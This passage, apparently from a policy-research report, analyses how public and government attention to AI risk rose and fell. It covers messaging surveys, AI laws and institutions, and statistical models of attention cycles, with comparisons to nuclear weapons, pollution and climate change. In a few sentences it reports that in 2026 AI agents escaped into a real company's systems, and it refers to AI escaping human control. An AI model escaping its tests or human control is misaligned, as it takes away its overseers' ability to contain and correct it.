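Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and may reject the message to defend themselves. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement sounds unrealistic to them. They also respond less to dangers unconnected to their own lives, and a parent can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot much more easily than a machine taking over the world.

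To test this, the group surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

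Forcing people to choose between messages reveals small preferences, but it does not show whether a losing message has any effect. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10. The extinction message could lose almost every comparison and still be worth sending, especially if it reached different people. Respondents also only said which message was most compelling, and the survey did not count petitions or letters. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average considerably, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health.

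The jobs theme did best in the comparison, but it may still fail to mobilise people. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political issue, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

The rest of the evidence also does not show that people find the danger unbelievable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely, but in the same month as their test, YouGov found that 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In the September survey by the Associated Press, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers. Americans do seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac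 found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

The events of 2026 also weaken the argument about personal experience, because the test took place before AI agents had escaped into a real company's systems. Coxon's warning about extinction helped start a national debate. It may have succeeded less because of its theme than because he gave up his job over it, which made it a story about a person rather than an abstract danger.

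A separate criticism is that repeated warnings lose their effect. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 never happened, and those six months passed without a catastrophe. Someone who remembers such episodes may reasonably expect the next warning to be wrong too.

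How much a quiet period counts against a warning depends on what the warning claimed. In September 2026 the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the risk were exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of getting through the first three years safely would be 0.9^0.3, or about 97 percent. Someone who began by considering this estimate and no risk at all equally likely should, after three quiet years, still give the estimate a probability of about 49 percent. A prediction of disaster within six months would be much easier to refute.

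The public may not reason this way, but the polls show little sign of fatigue. Pew's figure for concern was as high in 2026 as in 2023, after three years of warnings. The best evidence of fatigue is the dip among older people in Gallup's series, but that question was about harm in general. People may tire of hearing about extinction and still believe it could happen, in which case their attention would fall without their answers to pollsters changing.

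The history of nuclear weapons suggests that campaigning on nearer dangers can draw attention to a larger one, but that the attention may not last. Fallout helped campaigners draw attention to the weapons, much as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, but that attention collapsed after the test ban. Attention won by a campaign about chatbots and children could also collapse if a law made chatbots safer for children but did nothing about AI that escapes human control.

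## Artificial intelligence: what governments did as attention rose and fell

By the end of 2023, public interest in the risk of human extinction from AI had fallen back, but governments were only beginning to respond. They had set up new institutions and agreed on new rules. If the surge in attention worked like a ratchet, those institutions and rules should have survived the quieter years that followed.

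### What the surge of 2023 created

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network, but depend on companies for access.

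In December EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Member states were discussing general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared, so the idea of regulating these models predated the surge in attention, though the surge influenced the rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. Early in 2024 the Commission created an AI Office to supervise these companies.

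The table follows six of these creations to the end of 2025 and sorts what happened to them by Peters and Hogwood's categories.

| Created in 2023 or early 2024 | What happened by the end of 2025 | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Summits on AI safety | France changed the theme to "action" in February 2025 | Succession |
| British AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower remit that left out bias | Succession |
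| American AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | Succession |
| Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Termination |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Took effect on schedule in August 2025 | No change |
| European AI Office | Continued | No change |

All six began as initiations. Three then went through a succession, one ended and two continued. The count is only illustrative, because Peters and Hogwood classified organisations. Only the two institutes and the AI Office are organisations, and none of them closed.

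"Termination" describes the end of Biden's order better than "succession" does. A lenient researcher could call it a succession because Trump issued his own order on AI three days after revoking Biden's, but in the new order he told agencies to find and undo what they had done under the old one.

The new names don't reliably show how much each institute changed. The British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities much as before. The American institute kept testing too, but the government now also wanted it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

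The measures that lasted unchanged were harder to abolish. A president can revoke an executive order alone on his first day in office, whereas repealing the EU's rules would require a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. Six cases are too few to prove that legal form determines what survives, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created by law, has been similarly durable.

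### Signs that interest had fallen

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models in risky uses and could give the public a false sense of security.

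The veto is better evidence of strong opposition than of fading interest. Bills that nobody cares about usually die in committee, but this one reached the governor after months of public argument between technology companies and some of the world's best-known AI researchers.

The Paris summit of February 2025 belonged to the series that began at Bletchley, but the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although Britain complained partly that it did not deal adequately with national security. Late in 2025 Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, wrote in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". Whittlestone suggested possible causes, including changes of government, competing priorities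 and a stronger sense of international rivalry.

Legislative activity, however, increased after searches about extinction had subsided. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose by 21 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that the number of AI laws in American states rose from 49 to 131 over the same period. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

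These counts include laws about faked videos and support for research, so legislators may have discussed AI more while worrying less about catastrophe. Whittlestone's description fits extreme risks and national governments best, and a count of all AI legislation would not have shown the decline she saw.

### Kingdon's policy window

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that when governments act on a problem depends on three largely independent "streams". In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will meet. Someone, often a legislator with a bill already written, has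 to use the window before it closes. Whittlestone's advice follows the same logic. She urged her colleagues to draft regulations that had no chance of passing in 2025, so that they would be ready if an incident revived interest.

SB 1047 and a later California bill, SB 53, allow an unusually close comparison because state senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Newsom decided on both. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require the audits or the shutdown ability that SB 1047 would have, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

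The problem stream was much the same for both bills. Public interest in extinction was low in both years, and no AI disaster happened in between. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after Adam Raine's death, but SB 53 does not deal with teenagers and chatbots.

The proposal had changed much more. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended openness and incident reporting. Wiener rewrote his bill along those lines. Anthropic then endorsed the new bill, SB 53, and other companies opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

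Kingdon's theory fits both outcomes, since each bill had a recognised problem and a finished text, but only SB 53 had the governor's support. There was evidence that SB 1047 lacked this political will before the veto. Less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, so "political will" is not just another name for the result here.

A simpler explanation, which requires no theory of windows, is that a weaker bill met less resistance. A bill with SB 53's terms in 2024 would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but nobody proposed one. Both bills reached Newsom in a quiet period, so the comparison does count against the idea that governments pass laws when public attention peaks.

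### Congress after the surge of 2026

In September 2026 Congress was paying attention to AI and had many proposals, but its members did not agree on what to do. They had introduced dozens of bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. By 16 September, the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

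The elections gave Democrats control of Congress, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Kingdon expected such changes of control to open a policy window, because new leaders bring new priorities.

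The opening for new AI laws may still be narrow. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats would therefore need four Republican senators to pass a typical bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether AI companies should need licences and when they should be liable for harm.

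Members of Congress are also competing over who will handle AI. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders lobbied in November against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A single panel could give AI steady attention, but the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy suggests that it could also become friendly with the industry and keep critics out. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus cannot pass or block anything, but it may keep some members interested after news coverage declines.

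The parties have so far cooperated most on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from energy costs from data centres. By early December Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced models, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on what such a law should contain.

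### What binds and what does not

The table lists the main measures of 2026 and their legal force in early December.

| Measure | Status | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
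| Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI by employers | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No |
| White House accord with six technology companies | Signed in September 2026 | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | No |
| US rule on Chinese use of restricted chips abroad | Issued on 16 November 2026 | Yes |

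The EU's fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties by 16 months for high-risk uses such as recruitment and by a year for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready.

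New York's law will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it does not depend on Congress for its legal basis. Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the new Congress is unlikely to help him by overriding those laws. Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to National Law Review.

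Governments decided on every binding safety measure in the table before the surge of September 2026. The EU's power to fine developers comes from a deal made in December 2023, and the EU decided to delay the high-risk duties during the quiet period. This timing matters for the ratchet because matching laws to public attention by the date they took effect would credit the latest surge with measures that came from the previous one.

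The measures agreed in September are weaker. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and outside safety audits. The accord leaves room for regulation later, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Democratic leaders of House committees have since asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but Democrats will gain subpoena power in January.

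### The dialogue with China

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an agreement to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House version, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, both sides also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for applicable technologies. The Chinese statement does not mention that term and calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". Neither account describes a duty to slow development or a penalty for failing to disclose an incident.

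The United States and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. The new dialogue is the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), so it partly revives an effort that had lapsed.

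Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release. That would be more useful than a general exchange of views, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

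Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI, but he described it in two ways in the same interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to human involvement in "any military decisions" and then only in major operations. Either version would be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though the narrower one would still allow a machine to choose targets in a small raid.

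### Opponents, supporters and the appeal to competition

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify, because the original developer might be liable for what a stranger did with the model. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the most powerful models. Trump warns that regulation could harm innovation and regards the industry as vital to international competition and the stock market. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

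The argument that regulation would give China an advantage is stronger against some proposals than others. A pause in development could let a rival catch up if it did not also pause. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident takes a large company little effort, so a law like SB 53 gives China little advantage.

Supporters answer that companies cannot be trusted to restrain themselves when so much money is at stake. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because people struggle more to understand why they act as they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette. Phil Aroneanu, who leads a campaign to halt development of the most advanced models, thinks a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

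In 2025 investors and executives from the AI industry put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Aroneanu's organisation has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement. Such spending can stop a bill without reducing attention to the subject, and advertisements attacking a bill may make more people aware of it.

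Appeals to competition with China can change what politicians discuss about AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) searched for keywords in 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2019. The share mentioning international competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter, but the share mentioning ethical and social issues also grew, from almost nothing to about half, so rivalry with China did not displace those issues. A tweet could count towards both shares.

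Schiff also compared these messages with 4.9 million public posts that used the hashtag #AI. When public posts rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week, which Schiff reports as a 22 percent increase over an average of 6.66. His total for Congress implies an average of about nine a week, which would make the increase nearer 16 percent. The estimated effect was close to zero for messages about competition. Congress's interest in China therefore probably didn't come from these users, and Schiff suggests that legislators may rely on military and geopolitical experts.

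The estimated increase for ethics was 13 percent, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Congress posted only 413 messages on that theme in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Events such as a new product could also have prompted both groups to post in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters, so the result is weak evidence of how Congress will respond to the much wider alarm of 2026.

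The autumn of 2026 is a clearer example of redirected attention. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Congress soon had two hearings with Huang and several proposals to restrict chip sales to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department issued its November rule under existing law. The rule aims to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

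Some supporters of AI safety rules welcome this because limits on chip exports could slow the development of dangerous models in China. But those limits would not stop an American company's agents from escaping a test. Senator Elizabeth Warren also used the affair to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves.

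## Comparing the cases: tests that tell cycles from spirals

By December 2026 the surge of attention to AI was three months old, and it was too early to tell where attention would settle. The older cases have longer records, and six tests help to compare them. In the table of predictions below, "cycle" means Downs's account, in which boredom, costs and competing issues reduce attention while the problem remains.

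| Test | Cycle | Spiral | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline after the peak | Close to the old one | Higher or lower, depending on whether journalists and the public follow one another more or less than before | Higher for years |
| Coverage just before the decline | More about costs and sacrifices | No particular theme | More routine news from new institutions |
| What attention follows | Events at first, then boredom, even if the danger continues | Earlier attention, even without new events | Events and the work of new institutions |
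| How a burst decays | Gradually, to the old baseline | Slowly, after a build-up before the peak | It levels off above the old baseline |
| Sizes of changes | A few large rises, many moderate falls | Mostly tiny, with a few huge ones in either direction | A few large rises, smaller falls |
| Spacing of peaks | Regular in a strict cycle, though Downs gave no interval | Irregular | No prediction |

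In a chain reaction of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe, attention should keep growing for a while without a new event to prompt it. One case can match different columns at different stages.

### Quiet years before and after

A researcher comparing baselines needs two quiet periods of several years each, both excluding the surge. The median month is a safer measure than the average, because one accident can raise the average for a whole period without changing the level of attention in an ordinary month.

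Few of the cases have the necessary counts. Finnish coverage of algal blooms provides the best evidence of a ratchet. American coverage of modified crops was also much higher after its peak than before, but the data cover only two years after the decline. Attention to climate change was still higher in 2025 than in any year from 2010 to 2018, although the continuing fall in 2026 may erase that difference. Welfare is the only domestic area with a clear lasting increase in Peters and Hogwood's record of government activity, after correction for the unequal decades.

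For AI, the answer depends on the measure. Searches about extinction surged in 2023 and then fell back, as in a cycle, while concern rose and has not fallen back.

### Costs and the start of the decline

In the first wave of climate coverage, McComas and Shanahan found that costs became prominent before coverage fell, which is roughly the order Downs's explanation requires. A stricter test would check whether newspapers that wrote about costs early also cut their coverage early, as they should have if the discovery of costs turned readers away. The study covered only two newspapers, which is too few for that test.

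Attention to nuclear weapons declined after good news, the test ban and the thaw with Moscow, rather than after people balked at the cost. Americans mentioned pollution less during the 1970s even as they became more willing to pay to reduce it. The timing of costs therefore fits a cycle in only one of the three cases with any evidence.

### Real events or earlier attention

The obvious way to look for a spiral is to ask whether this month's attention depends on last month's, after allowing for real events. In its simplest form the equation is

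*A*ₜ = *a* + *bE*ₜ + *cA*ₜ₋₁

where *A* is attention and *E* is the number or severity of events. A large *b* means that attention follows events. A large *c* seems to mean that attention feeds on itself.

Loewenstein and Mather (1990), in *Dynamic processes in risk perception*, compared public concern with the actual severity of nine social problems over time. They also asked what psychological processes connected the two, and why concern followed some problems more accurately than others. According to the summary in Rogers (1997), *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, concern followed severity fairly closely, with no sign of short-term adaptation, in which people get used to a danger that is still present. Concern typically did not overshoot, and it seemed to "bubble up slowly" when a problem grew worse.

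This counts against the idea that concern is mainly a product of media excitement, but it also exposes a weakness in the equation. Suppose that each year people close 30 percent of the gap between their concern, *C*, and the severity of the problem, *S*:

*C*ₜ = *C*ₜ₋₁ + 0.3(*S*ₜ − *C*ₜ₋₁) = 0.3*S*ₜ + 0.7*C*ₜ₋₁

If severity doubles from 10 to 20 and stays there, concern rises from 10 to 13, then 15.1, 16.6 and 17.6. These people are learning slowly, without influencing one another, but an analyst could mistake the 0.7 coefficient on last year's concern for the branching ratio of a spiral. The number of stories per comparable event, which Kepplinger and Habermeier studied, is better evidence. Slow learning by readers does not explain why journalists would suddenly report more earthquakes of the same size.

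Government attention tracks the severity of a problem less closely than public concern does. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2011), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics*, note that scholars have found surprisingly weak links between the severity of a social problem and the attention governments give it. They attribute this to competition among problems. During a recession, a government may ignore a lesser problem that is getting worse, then take it up in a quiet year when it is no worse than before. An equation for policy attention therefore needs a measure of everything else on the agenda.

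Even a good set of measures may not reveal what caused what. When the measures rise together, yearly data cannot show which moved first. In the late 1960s American crime was rising, and press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings all jumped at about the same time. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, according to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. After 1968 the three measures of attention diverged. The paper treats the three as parts of one positive feedback process and concludes that none can be identified as the primary cause.

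Epidemics allow a sharper test because health agencies count cases and deaths every day. *Three dimensions of COVID‐19 risk perceptions and their socioeconomic correlates* compared American social media posts with these counts. In 2020 discussion of the risk often did not follow the counts and seemed to respond to big news, such as the announcement on 28 May that deaths had passed 100,000. In 2021 it generally followed cases and deaths, especially during the Delta and Omicron waves. The study suggests that people may have learned to judge the danger better. Because the public can shift from responding mainly to headlines to responding mainly to the danger, a test on the first months of a surge may give the wrong answer about the rest.

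*The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior*, a survey of Americans during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, shows how hard it is to identify boredom. Between 28 April and 26 May, people became less interested in preventive measures, which resembles Downs's fourth stage. But the share who expected more than 1,000 deaths also fell, even though the average perceived likelihood rose slightly. People may have lost interest in precautions because they expected a milder disease.

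Rogers surveyed residents of two Texas towns, Odessa and La Porte, in the spring of 1992 and again a year later. Between the surveys, a fire at a chemical plant caused an emergency in Odessa. La Porte residents had no accident to respond to, but their town was in a long public dispute over a hazardous-waste incinerator that did not yet exist. Rogers expected the dispute to change people's views more than the fire would, because residents encountered it repeatedly. He concluded that the social processes that keep a risk in public view matter at least as much as its physical and psychological features.

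### How a burst dies away

The shape of a surge in attention partly reveals its cause. After the Asian tsunami of December 2004, searches for "tsunami" jumped and then declined slowly. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" grew before a film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) used this contrast to separate outside shocks from growth by word of mouth. The study followed nearly five million YouTube videos for eight months. About 90 percent either had little activity or had views that looked random, but around 500,000 had a burst of views.

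They described the views with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event can cause later ones. The rate of views at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *V*(*t*) + Σ *μ*ᵢ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

*V* stands for views from outside the chain, such as those that come from the site featuring the video. The sum covers everyone who has already watched. Viewer *i* directly influences *μ*ᵢ others, and *φ* describes how their responses are spread over time, since some people click on a friend's link at once and others weeks later. The average of *μ*ᵢ is the branching ratio. Crane and Sornette assumed the delays follow a power law, 1/*t*^(1+*θ*), in which long waits are rare but not negligible.

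The model predicts different rates of decline, depending on what started the burst and how readily viewers pass the video on. The last two columns below convert the typical rates into daily views, for a video with 1,000 views on the first day after its peak.

| Type of burst | Growth before the peak | Decline after the peak | Views on day 10 | Views on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, ratio well below one | Very little | 1/*t*^1.4 | 40 | 2 |
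| Outside shock, ratio near one | Very little | 1/*t*^0.6 | 250 | 63 |
| Word of mouth, ratio near one | Considerable | 1/*t*^0.2 | 630 | 400 |

When the ratio is near one, many later viewers come at the end of long chains, and each link adds a delay, so the decline is slower. The theory gives the three exponents as 1 + *θ*, 1 − *θ* and 1 − 2*θ*, and a single value of *θ*, about 0.4, fits all of them. This is the most persuasive part of the result, because three unrelated kinds of decline would have been unlikely to fit the same value.

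Another part of the evidence is less persuasive because Crane and Sornette grouped the videos by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day. A video with less than a fifth of its views on that day must have had many on other days, so some difference in decay was bound to appear. Their check on growth before the peak is more independent. They regrouped the videos by rate of decline and found that those with the slowest decline had also grown the most beforehand.

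*Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (Mitchell and Cates, 2009) tested the model by simulation. The simulated series fell into the predicted classes, but their rates of decline varied much less than those of real videos. Something outside the model must therefore affect how quickly interest fades, so the speed of a single surge's decline is weak evidence of how the surge began.

Crane and Sornette inferred only whether the branching ratio was near one or well below it. To estimate a number for news, a researcher would record when each story appeared and try different values for the outside rate, the ratio and the delays. The best values are those that make the actual times most probable, which means that they maximise

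ln *L* = Σ ln *λ*(*t*ᵢ) − ∫ *λ*(*t*) d*t*

The sum rewards values that predict a high rate when stories appeared, and the integral penalises values that predict a high rate all the time. Suppose a newspaper archive contains 100 stories a week on average, and the best fit attributes 40 of them to outside events and the other 60 to earlier stories. Every 100 stories then lead to 60 more, so the ratio is 0.6.

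This estimate can easily be too high. For example, a climate summit produces two weeks of stories. If the researcher assumes that outside events arrive at a steady rate, the model will attribute most of those stories to journalists following one another. Using a separate record of summits, accidents and official reports reduces the error.

The model produces a rise and a long decline without boredom, costs or rival issues, so a curve shaped like Downs's does not confirm his explanation. A slow decline can also look like a ratchet. At the slowest rate in the table, attention after 1,000 days would still be a quarter of its level on the first day after the peak, which could look like a new baseline even though attention was still falling.

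### Many small changes and a few huge ones

Punctuated equilibrium predicts that most changes in policy will be tiny and a few enormous. Kurtosis measures this. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance:

*K* = average of (*x* − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x* − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose that of 100 yearly budget changes, 49 are rises of 1 percent, 49 are cuts of 1 percent, one is a rise of 50 percent and one is a cut of 50 percent. The average squared distance from the mean is 51, the average fourth power of the distance is about 125,000, and the kurtosis is 48. If half the budgets had instead risen by about 7 percent and the other half had fallen by as much, the average squared distance would be the same but the kurtosis would be 1.

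In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner applied this idea to American federal budgets since 1947. They found far more tiny yearly changes, and far more huge ones, than a bell curve would produce. Baumgartner and colleagues report that a later study found strikingly similar patterns of spending change in eight Western democracies. These findings are good evidence against the older view that budgets change only by small adjustments, and the later study shows that the pattern does not depend on American institutions.

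A sudden, large policy change is weaker evidence of a spiral, because pressure that builds up behind resistance can produce one even if nobody copies anyone else. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* compares policy to a pile of sand that grows grain by grain. Most landslides are small and a few are huge, and the grain that starts a huge one need not be unusual. Baumgartner and colleagues find that attention moves fairly easily from issue to issue in the early stages of policymaking, such as leaders' speeches, while laws and budgets resist change more. A budget can therefore jump because its rules delayed a response for ten years, even if public attention grew smoothly.

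Mixing quiet and volatile programmes also raises kurtosis. Suppose that changes in every programme follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in nine-tenths of the programmes and 20 in the rest. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, although no single programme is punctuated.

Kurtosis is little help in telling a cycle from a ratchet, because it uses fourth powers, which treat a fall the same as an equal rise. It also needs many observations. A single issue such as pollution or AI has a few dozen yearly changes at most, so one exceptional year could determine the result.

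### Evenly spaced peaks

Several peaks in a series are not enough to show that it has a period, because random numbers can produce similar waves. In 1927 the economist Eugen Slutsky demonstrated this by taking digits from the winning numbers of a Soviet government lottery and adding them up in overlapping groups of ten. The sums formed waves that closely resembled a chart of nineteenth-century English business cycles.

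The digits of π after the decimal point have no known pattern and make a convenient substitute for lottery numbers. Let each digit be the number of newsworthy accidents in a year: 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 and so on. Suppose that an accident holds attention for three years, so that attention in any year is the sum of that year's digit and the previous two. (Dividing by three would give the average and the same peaks.) From year 3 to year 21, attention is

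6, 10, 15, 16, 17, 13, 14, 13, 16, 22, 24, 25, 19, 14, 8, 13, 15, 18, 12

The accidents were patternless throughout, but attention still rose and fell in waves because neighbouring years share two of their three digits, so high years tend to be next to other high years. Attention peaked clearly in years 7, 14 and 20. From those peaks, an analyst could reasonably report a cycle of about seven years and perhaps explain it by the time the public takes to forget. That cycle would put the next peak around year 27, but attention that year is 14, almost exactly average, and the next clear peaks come in years 31 and 36.

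Attention to real dangers also carries over from month to month, since people remember an accident for more than a month and lawsuits continue for years. Each case here has three peaks and therefore only two gaps, which differ in length. Attention to nuclear weapons peaked around 1946, 1960 and 1982, with gaps of about 14 and 22 years. Climate coverage peaked around 1989, 2007 and 2021, with gaps of about 18 and 14 years. For AI, the peaks were in 2015, 2023 and 2026, with gaps of eight and three years.

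Peters and Hogwood give a reason to expect irregular peaks. They distinguish surges that follow events, such as wars and energy crises, from those that follow a change in political priorities, as when President Reagan replaced President Carter. Wars don't follow a schedule, and although elections do, their winners do not always care about the same issues. The clearest regular pattern in any of the cases is the summer peak in Finnish coverage of algae.

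### The cases side by side

| Case | Baseline after the peak | Before the decline | Attention followed | Decay | Sizes of changes | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, US | No comparable count | No data on coverage | Not pollution levels alone | Fast after 1970, shape not measured | No data | About 1970 and 1990 |
| Love Canal and Alar | No data | No data | Events and other people's alarm | No data | No data | One surge each |
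| Nuclear weapons, US | Very low, earlier baseline not measured | A treaty and a thaw | Visible tests more than arsenals | Steep after 1963 | No data | Uneven |
| Nuclear power, US | No comparable count | No data | Hearings and disputes before the 1979 accident, then accidents | Opposition fell within months of the accident | No data for this field alone | After accidents |
| Modified crops, US | Higher, but only two years | More business reporting | Scientific reports and a food recall | Halved by 2003–04 | No data | 1987 and 2000 |
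| Algal blooms, Finland | Higher | No data | Blooms and official monitoring | Falls every winter | No data | Every summer |
| Climate change | Higher until 2025, now uncertain | Costs, in the first wave | Summits, weather and statements by groups | Slow since 2021 | No data | Uneven |
| AI | Near the old level after 2023, unknown after 2026 | No data | Warnings, and incidents in 2026 | Within months in 2023, unknown for 2026 | No data | Uneven |

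Punctuated equilibrium has strong support as an account of budgets in general, but the column for sizes of changes is empty because none of these histories includes a statistical test of it. The missing baselines are a more serious gap, since the cycle and ratchet accounts differ most on baselines.

Only the algae have evenly spaced peaks. Attention usually faded faster than concern or the institutions created during the surge, most clearly for pollution, nuclear weapons and AI. Surges rarely began when the danger was at its worst. The waste at Love Canal had been in the ground for 25 years when attention surged, and critics were already attacking nuclear power in hearings before a reactor melted down.

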